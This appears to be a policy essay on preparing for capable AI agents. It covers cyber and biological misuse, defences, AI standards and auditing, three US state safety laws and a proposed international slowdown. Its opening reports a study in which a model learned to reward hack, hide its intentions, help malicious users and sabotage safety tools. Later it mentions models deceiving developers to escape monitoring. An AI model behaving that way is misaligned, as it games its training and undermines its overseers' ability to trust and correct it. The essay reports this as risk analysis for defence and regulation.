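An experiment from November 2025 shows how this can happen. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about an experimental model trained on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. After the usual remedy, safety training on chat-style questions, it behaved well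 in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training both worked better.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the cycle. OpenAI and Apollo did so when separate researchers built the environments for their final check. But a test becomes weaker evidence each time a developer uses it to choose between repairs, since the chosen repair may only suit that test. Twenty cycles will use up many more tests than four, so anyone planning for a slow decade should start building a reserve of unused tests now and have someone other than the developers hold it.

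## Protecting software, health and infrastructure against misuse

An aligned model does what its users intend, so alignment alone does not stop criminals from misusing it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that protection is weak in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small team with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. The rest of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as from software that is harder to break into and buildings where diseases spread less easily.

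If capable agents take another decade to arrive, defenders will have less time to prepare than most other people, because attackers don't need a capable agent. An agent that fails nine times out of ten is useless to most employers, but an attacker who uses it against a thousand companies still breaks into a hundred.

### The adaptation window

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in leading models and when it spreads to cheap, widely available ones. Although the best model costs more to train every year, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less uranium every year, until officials have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. A government can track a few leading companies, but not everyone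 who can run a model that was impressive two years ago.

The window before open-weight models match the leading closed models is short at present. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performs about as well as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Capabilities take longer to reach ordinary computers. Toner says it is often a couple of years before a laptop with a good gaming chip can do what once took a world-class computing cluster.

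A defence is ready in time if

s ≤ w + g

where s is its serial time, w is how long before the ability appears that work begins, and g is the gap before the ability spreads. With a gap of half a year, a three-year project has to start at least two and a half years before any model has the ability it guards against. Toner wants to widen the window at both ends, by delaying the release of open equivalents and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Delay seems likely to add months, while a good forecast could add years.

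Much of the warning time for cyberattacks has already passed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. By December, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run against a much better protected network, where the testers had not deliberately planted a way in. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. But if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, one without effective safeguards could match this by about the middle of 2027.

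### How much society can absorb

Bernardi and colleagues sort defences by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Avoidance reduces attempts, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one does. For a power grid, avoidance could mean agreements that help police to prosecute attackers abroad. Defence could mean patching flaws before attackers find them, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid. The effects multiply:

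expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

Halving all three factors cuts the harm to an eighth, so several mediocre measures can reduce harm more than one good one. But AI makes attempts easier. If attempts rise tenfold, the product of the other two factors has to fall by 90% to keep the harm the same.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for relying mainly on such protections. They expect most organisations to adopt AI slowly but accept that attackers won't. They object to restricting models because protection would then depend on a single barrier, which one advance that made training cheaper could remove. To keep that barrier in place, governments would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

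Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet, when worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers could take down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving operating systems and installing fixes faster. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person were free to everyone, but people came to use them mostly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that earlier government help might have reduced the harm.

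But society recovered from the worms because people could repair the machines, and nobody can do that for the victims of an engineered pandemic. Stopping 99% of attacks would be very good for a bank, but if 100 groups each try once to start a pandemic against defences that effective, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Toner, who also favours resilience, doubts it would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

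Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack takes many more steps once the attacker has the information. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can block those steps whether or not AI is involved. This is a good answer, though screening DNA orders also restricts access. It is easier to enforce because it applies to companies that ship physical goods rather than to people who copy files. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept modest delays to model releases that give defenders time to prepare. Resilience looks right as the main strategy for software. For pandemics, even a six-month delay is valuable if somebody uses it to build defences.

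They think governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. If so, another decade before capable agents arrive should help resilience more than it helps restrictions.

### What attackers exploited in late 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that attackers were using agent software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission.

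None of the weaknesses was new, but an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, which helps defenders detect them, although later versions may be stealthier.

Officials learned late that cyberattacks were rising. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in attacks to September. A government that waits for clear statistics could lose a good part of a six-month window.

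Reports of unauthorised access rose more steeply in Japan, where companies must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies reported fewer than 200 cases a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

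The number of separate attacks may have risen less than that, because breaking into one supplier can expose many of its customers, each of which may have to file a report. In November, an attack on one service, KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that breaches at outsourced services stayed below ten a month until the summer, then reached 52 of 237 cases in November. *Double Trouble* suggests that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but the published figures don't show how many. Shared suppliers are an obvious place for defenders to start, since securing one protects all its customers.

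### Replacing old code and old equipment

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, languages that let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of serious flaws in major products to this kind of error. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google began writing new Android code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. It reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years.

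That worked partly because old code gets safer as people find its flaws. Google estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. AI weakens this argument by finding flaws that people missed. Martin's article of 3 November reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Old code that looked safe enough to leave may now need rewriting, though AI can do much of the translation.

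For the most critical components, engineers can go further and prove that the code does what its specification requires. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but its developers estimated that building and verifying a second, similar system would take about eight. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. It gave professional hackers control of one part of the onboard computer, and they couldn't reach the flight controls from there. AI should now shorten the proof far more than it shortens the work of fitting verified software into existing products.

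Industrial equipment changes more slowly. Controllers in power stations and water works often stay in use for 10 to 15 years or longer. If a utility replaces controllers only when they wear out after 15 years, it will have replaced about 13% of them after two years and 67% after ten. San Francisco's transit agency agreed in 2024 to pay Hitachi Rail $212 million towards replacing a train control system that loads its software from floppy disks. The full upgrade is due to finish in 2033 or 2034.

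More funding can speed up some of this work. The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2024 that replacements for some of the most worrying air traffic control systems were at least ten years away. In 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion for an overhaul, and the government set a target of finishing by the end of 2028. The target may not be met, but it suggests that underfunding caused part of the expected delay.

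The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Most operators can't replace their equipment by then, but they can disconnect machines that don't need to be online, practise running equipment by hand and buy spares. Spares take planning too, since an advisory council to the US president reported in 2024 that large power transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. AI labour won't do much to relieve a shortage of transformer factories.

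### When AI helps the defender more

AI can greatly shorten the search for software flaws. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Today's models are much better than the ones those systems used.

Getting repairs to users is harder, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks from Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The faster attackers can do this, the longer users are exposed. If customers take 30 days to install a fix, and the time needed to build an attack from it falls from 30 days to one, attackers gain 29 days in which to use it.

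Finding more software flaws means more fixes to install. The Record reports that the NCSC has warned people to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers decades of neglected problems. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need to test an update before installing it on a scanner that patients depend on.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives a more general reason to expect attackers to benefit from AI first, in a post covered by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal that defenders rarely get. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the same outage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon suggests judging automation partly by how far its effects reach and whether somebody can reverse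 them.

Defensive AI should help most where a company owns the code, can test repairs on a copy and can update every user at once, and least with old equipment that nobody fully understands. Over a decade, the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on whether flaws are fixed faster than new ones appear. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the surge in reported vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time. If he is right, a decade's delay favours defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has fixed. The advantage will be smaller if companies keep using AI to write new code faster than anyone can check it.

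### What the trial with 153 novices showed

People worry that AI could coach someone with no training through dangerous biology lab work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The novices did real laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

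In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Because so few people finished, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial does count against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the adaptation window had opened. In hindsight, the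 warning seems to have been appropriately early, coming before most of the practical help did.

The results are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. If poor manual skill was the main obstacle, better models may help only slowly. But newer models are better at interpreting images and following a long project, and their users have had more practice. The lasting finding is that high scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. The results also came out about six months after the trial ended, a delay roughly as long as the whole cyber window. Governments could fund a standing laboratory to repeat the trial with each generation of models, which would avoid several months of setup each time.

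### Defences that don't depend on the pathogen

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want it. Non-profits such as IBBIS and SecureDNA offer free screening tools, so the remaining cost is mostly staff time. The main gap is coverage, since a customer refused by one company can turn to another that doesn't screen. The software also needs regular updates. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI-designed variants of known toxins could escape screening, and worked with the software's suppliers on a fix that caught most of them.

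Monitoring wastewater takes longer to set up, because it needs sampling sites, laboratories and people who know what normal results look like. The US began its national system in September 2020 and covered roughly 40% of the population within about three years. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found a week earlier is a fifth of the size. Most sites test for known diseases, but detecting an unfamiliar virus requires sequencing large amounts of genetic material, and AI may help to interpret the results.

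Cleaning indoor air works against any airborne pathogen, known or unknown. In a standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is the dose a person breathes in. Tripling the supply of clean air cuts d to a third, which would reduce a 30% risk of infection at a meeting to about 11%. Putting a $300 portable filter in each of roughly three million American classrooms would cost about $900 million, plus replacements. Rebuilding ventilation takes much longer. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that about 36,000 American schools needed to update or replace their heating, ventilation or cooling systems.

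Protective equipment is the quickest of these measures to put in place if governments buy it before an outbreak. If reusable respirators cost $30 each, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. During an outbreak, governments may be unable to buy enough masks even if they have the money, because every country wants them from the same factories.

Almost every defence has a part that officials could settle this year and another that takes much longer.

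| Defence | What needs mainly a decision | What needs years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Require safer languages for new code and automatic updates | Rewrite old code and prove critical parts correct |
| Industrial systems | Disconnect unnecessary links and rehearse manual operation | Replace controllers and build up spare equipment |
| DNA orders | Make screening compulsory | Extend it to other countries and to machines that print DNA in the laboratory |
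| Wastewater | Keep existing sites open | Build a network that can recognise unfamiliar pathogens |
| Indoor air | Set a standard and buy portable filters | Refit schools, hospitals and offices |
| Protective equipment | Buy reusable respirators | Build factories that can expand production quickly |

A decision can also take years. The US government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and its 2024 rules still applied only to buyers with federal research funding. This delay is political, unlike the time it takes to build a transformer factory, and a single serious incident could end it within weeks. Officials should have the rules drafted and the software tested before that happens.

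Defences are also easy to neglect when nobody is using them. The US distributed about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 1% of what officials thought a severe pandemic would require. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the national wastewater monitoring programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million. If capable agents take another decade, funding to maintain defences may be harder to protect than funding to build them, particularly after several years without an attack.

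## Standards, auditors and regulators

A single parliamentary vote can require companies to make their AI agents safe, but inspectors would then have nothing to measure, no pass mark and little idea how companies might cheat. Filling those gaps takes years, and some of the steps have to happen in order.

### From a measurement to an enforceable rule

Suppose a government wants agents that run payrolls to be reliable. Somebody has to choose a measure of reliability, and the choice matters because an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score on the Princeton team's measure of consistency and zero on Google's strict one. A committee then turns the measure into a technical standard, with a test procedure and a pass mark. A law requires companies to meet the standard, and inspectors learn to run the test and to notice when a company has prepared a special version of its agent for it. Companies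 will still argue about what the rule means until a regulator brings some cases, from which lawmakers can also learn what to revise.

| Step | Real example | Time taken | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement method | The first full study of accident risk at American reactors | 3 years (1972–75) | A working technology to study |
| Technical standard | The first European standard for the AI Act | 3 years 5 months from the request | A measurement method |
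| Law | The AI Act, from proposal to publication | 3 years 3 months | Nothing, but it is hard to enforce without a standard |
| Trained inspectors | An American nuclear inspector | About 2 years after an engineering degree | A method to learn |
| Cases | Complaints against Google and Facebook under Europe's data protection law | 8 months for Google, 4 years 7 months for Facebook | A law in force and staff to investigate |
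| Revision | The AI Act's first amendment, from proposal to adoption | About half a year | Ideally, some cases |

Privacy campaigners filed complaints against Google and Facebook on the same day in May 2018. The French regulator fined Google in January 2019, but the Irish regulator took until January 2023 to fine Facebook's owner. The law was the same, so most of the difference in timing came from the regulators and their procedures.

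The steps in the table take 13 to 17 years if done one after another. Lawmakers can write the law before the standard exists, and inspectors can train while the committee works, which cuts the total to roughly eight to twelve years. That just about fits into a slow decade if someone starts on the measurements now. AI labour could speed up the studies and the drafting, but it won't do much to shorten hearings, appeals or the time committees need to reach agreement.

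### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company has to make such a system accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, and the law leaves the details to harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but one that does gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators start by assuming it has met the matching legal requirement. Without the standards, companies and inspectors have to guess what "appropriate" means.

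The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the EU's standards for high-risk AI systems are late. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

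The EU gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which it adopted in mid-2026. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: duties began for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and agents run on.
- 2 August 2026: most other rules began to apply, and enforcement started.
- 2 December 2027: duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, 16 months later than planned.
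- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, a year later than planned.

The law will therefore take full effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendment wasted an opportunity. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed the law without fixing this. The delay was still better than enforcing rules whose content nobody had settled, but it also showed companies that a deadline may move if they wait.

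For agents, the bigger gap is in the rules for general-purpose models, for which the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity. If the Commission made the request in January 2027 and the work went at the same pace as before, the first standard would appear in June 2030. That would be well in time if capable agents arrive in 2036, but too late if they arrive in 2028. Making the request would take almost no effort, so there is little reason to wait.

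### Three American state laws

In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. The California Legislature passed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of its text.

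All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish, follow and annually review a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

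| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
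| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developers pay the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical incident only if it led to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's October 2026 incidents, which hurt nobody, would probably not have qualified.

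The laws also let developers write most of their own rules. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but no law sets a minimum for what it must promise there. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to replace "we will stop training if a model passes this test" with "we will consider appropriate measures". Publishing the frameworks discourages this, since journalists and rivals can compare them, but it's a weak substitute for a standard.

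A legislature can act quickly when it wants to, as Illinois did with its AI safety bill. The bill had been idle for a year when it returned to the Senate in May 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a senator filed the first amendment on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. The governor signed it on 6 July. Audits start in 2028, which gives developers time to build compliance programmes, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and also allows time for an auditing profession to form.

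### Who will do the audits

An Illinois auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Accounting firms have few people who understand frontier models, and research groups such as METR have little experience of auditing. Many of the other people who understand the models work for the developers, so accounting firms and research groups seem most likely to start by working in partnership.

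The number of people Illinois needs is small. If ten companies meet the definition and each audit takes eight people four months, the total is about 27 person-years of work a year, perhaps half of it technical. The shortage would come later, if governments wanted audits of the many firms that adapt agents for banks or hospitals. Suppose that takes 1,000 auditors, the world starts with 30, and training takes two years. If each auditor trains one newcomer at a time, the number doubles every two years and reaches about 1,000 after ten. If each trains two at a time, it takes between six and seven years. (These are invented numbers, and they assume that nobody leaves.)

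Two years is a reasonable guess for training someone with a technical degree as an auditor. Nuclear inspectors need about that long, and accountants usually need a year or two of supervised work before they get a licence. Higher pay could draw experienced people out of AI companies sooner. Agents could also read far more logs than any human team, although an auditor who relied on Claude to audit Anthropic would have a conflict of interest.

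Auditors in Illinois should have better access than METR had when it assessed Anthropic. METR could say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but could not publish that evidence. The Illinois auditor has a right to see all reasonably necessary materials unredacted, though the developer may insist on reading rooms and restrict note-taking. The copy that goes to the state may also be redacted, so the auditor could be the only outsider who sees everything. But its job is to check whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

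The developer also chooses the auditor and pays it. Illinois forbids tying the fee to the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less. AI developers are much more visible than Gujarati factories, so their audits are probably more accurate to begin with. Even so, Illinois, which will charge developers fees from 2027 to cover its own costs, could pay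 auditors from a similar fund without waiting for new technology.

### How long nuclear inspection took

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because governments knew from the beginning that a single accident could be a disaster. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate the industry. Congress didn't separate these jobs until 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. In 1978 it began stationing inspectors permanently at plants, where previously they had travelled from regional offices.

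In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, but noticed their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for other plants, but the company never sent them out. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after the same kind of valve failure, and part of the reactor core melted. In 1979, 25 years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a presidential commission concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as it was then organised and staffed, could not do its job.

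Within months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put resident inspectors at every site. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by 2000. Inspection can't explain all of the drop, since owners also lost money whenever a reactor stopped. In 2000 the NRC introduced its present inspection system, which concentrates inspectors' time on the parts of a plant that contribute most to risk. The system relies on methods from a risk study finished in 1975.

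AI regulators can copy parts of nuclear regulation without waiting decades, including separate agencies and resident inspectors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors, except that the company invites them and could presumably ask them to leave. Regulators can't copy the experience of nuclear inspectors, because a reactor inspected in 1980 was still much the same machine in 2000, while an AI inspector may face a new model every few months.

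### Testing bodies and incident reports

Governments can build technical teams quickly when they pay for them. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. By 2026 the institute was running the network attack tests on OpenAI's Astra models. It works mainly through agreements with companies, so it can learn a lot about a model but lacks a regulator's power to stop the model's release.

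New York has the legal powers to oversee AI developers but is only now hiring staff. In September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported the state AI oversight office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement team in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The new office can register developers and receive reports, but it will probably need years before it can challenge a developer's technical claims.

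Incident reports are the least expensive way for such an office to learn about failures. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, depend largely on news stories and so miss incidents that stay inside a company. The state laws should capture some of these, but individual reports remain confidential and only anonymised summaries are published. With perhaps ten developers reporting, a summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying one of them. The NRC, by contrast, publishes event reports that name the plant, so engineers elsewhere can check whether their own plants have the same faulty component.

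Secrecy is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but at least other regulators should see the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. States could also ask for reports of near misses like the one at Davis-Besse. Reporting is valuable early because a warning in 2027 is useful that year, and a longer record makes later warnings easier to interpret.

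### Liability and insurance

Liability puts pressure on companies without requiring the state to know in advance what a safe agent looks like. The EU has partly extended it to AI. Its revised product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. But the rules do not cover a firm's purely financial losses, which may be the most common harm that agents cause, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

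None of the three American laws gives injured people a new right to sue over a breach of its safety duties, though ordinary negligence law still applies. Their fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the same developer.

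Insurers could make liability more useful by charging careless companies more, but they need claims data to calculate premiums. With k independent claims, the margin of error on the claim rate is about 2/√k of the rate itself. Four claims therefore give a margin of about 100%, which is almost useless to an insurer, while a hundred give about 20%. For now, some insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A decade of slow progress would produce many claims about botched refunds and leaked data, although frequent changes of model would make the older claims less informative.

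Insurers can learn little about catastrophes from claims for small harms, and they had the same difficulty with nuclear power. In 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top. That got the plants built, but it also gave their owners less reason to fear a very large accident. AI companies may ask governments for similar protection, and governments should at least ask for inspection rights in return.

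### Rules that go out of date

The main argument against regulating early is that lawmakers will write today's assumptions into law, as they have already done. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by what people used it for, and lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws goes back to an American executive order of 2023. Kaplan of Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the laws also count. The largest Claude models may still be above the threshold. But a developer that kept a model just below it would not have to file release or incident reports for that model, however capable it was.

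Choosing a better number is hard. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't capture the second stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A law that used it would therefore go out of date as developers moved more of the work into that stage.

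Lawmakers can allow for this by setting review dates. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify them, which is difficult when a threshold is based on secret training runs. The department can only make recommendations, but New York's new office can issue regulations itself, including extra reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

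Another answer is to define duties by outcome. "Do not materially contribute to more than 50 deaths" will mean the same in 2036, whatever agents run on. But a regulator has to act before the deaths occur, so it needs to estimate the risk beforehand, and the measurement for that is still missing. Outcome duties work best for frequent, visible harms such as wrongful payments, where a regulator can count failures and set fines accordingly.

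### Regulators that serve the industry

Companies have a strong interest in how the rules turn out, and few other people follow the details. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor then negotiated changes that reduced those limits to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law also lacks the outside audit included in earlier drafts. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications and protecting proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the Illinois start date from 2027 to 2028. Industry involvement can improve a law, as specifying who can be an auditor did here, but outsiders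 have difficulty telling helpful corrections from favours to companies.

Formal independence does not guarantee good oversight either. In 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, to shut down by the end of the year so that engineers could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let it run until February 2002. Engineers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the decision. By then the agency was 27 years old and had experienced staff and a resident inspector at the plant.

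A decade's delay gives companies more time to win over their regulators, so rules can be captured even if they are written early. Regulators would be harder to capture if they published the reasons for each exemption, used auditors the developer didn't choose, and employed staff who could tell when a company's technical excuse is wrong. Without such staff, a regulator has to take the company's word even if nobody has tried to influence it.

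Expert staff also stay useful longer than any other part of this system. A rule about 2027's models may be worthless by 2033, but a person who has spent six years investigating agents can help write the next one, and is useful from the first serious incident. Keeping these people is difficult. An agency that hires 20 people a year and loses a fifth of its staff annually levels off at about 100, with an average of five years' experience. If AI companies hire away two fifths each year, it levels off at about 50, with half the experience. New York and Illinois will charge their administrative costs to developers, so they could raise salaries without asking taxpayers for more, but they would be competing for staff with the same companies that fund them.

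## An agreed international delay and how it could be checked

Governments can slow down the AI companies in their own countries, but few want to while a rival's companies carry on. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) explains that a country that slows down alone gives up its lead, and the dangerous systems still arrive because its rivals keep going. A deliberate delay therefore needs an agreement that each side can check without trusting the other.

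The most detailed proposal for an agreed international delay is Plan A, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story because the authors think most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In the story, the American government makes wise decisions, because the authors want to show where they would lead, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The authors don't expect governments to follow the plan, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did.

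### Ten years of slower progress

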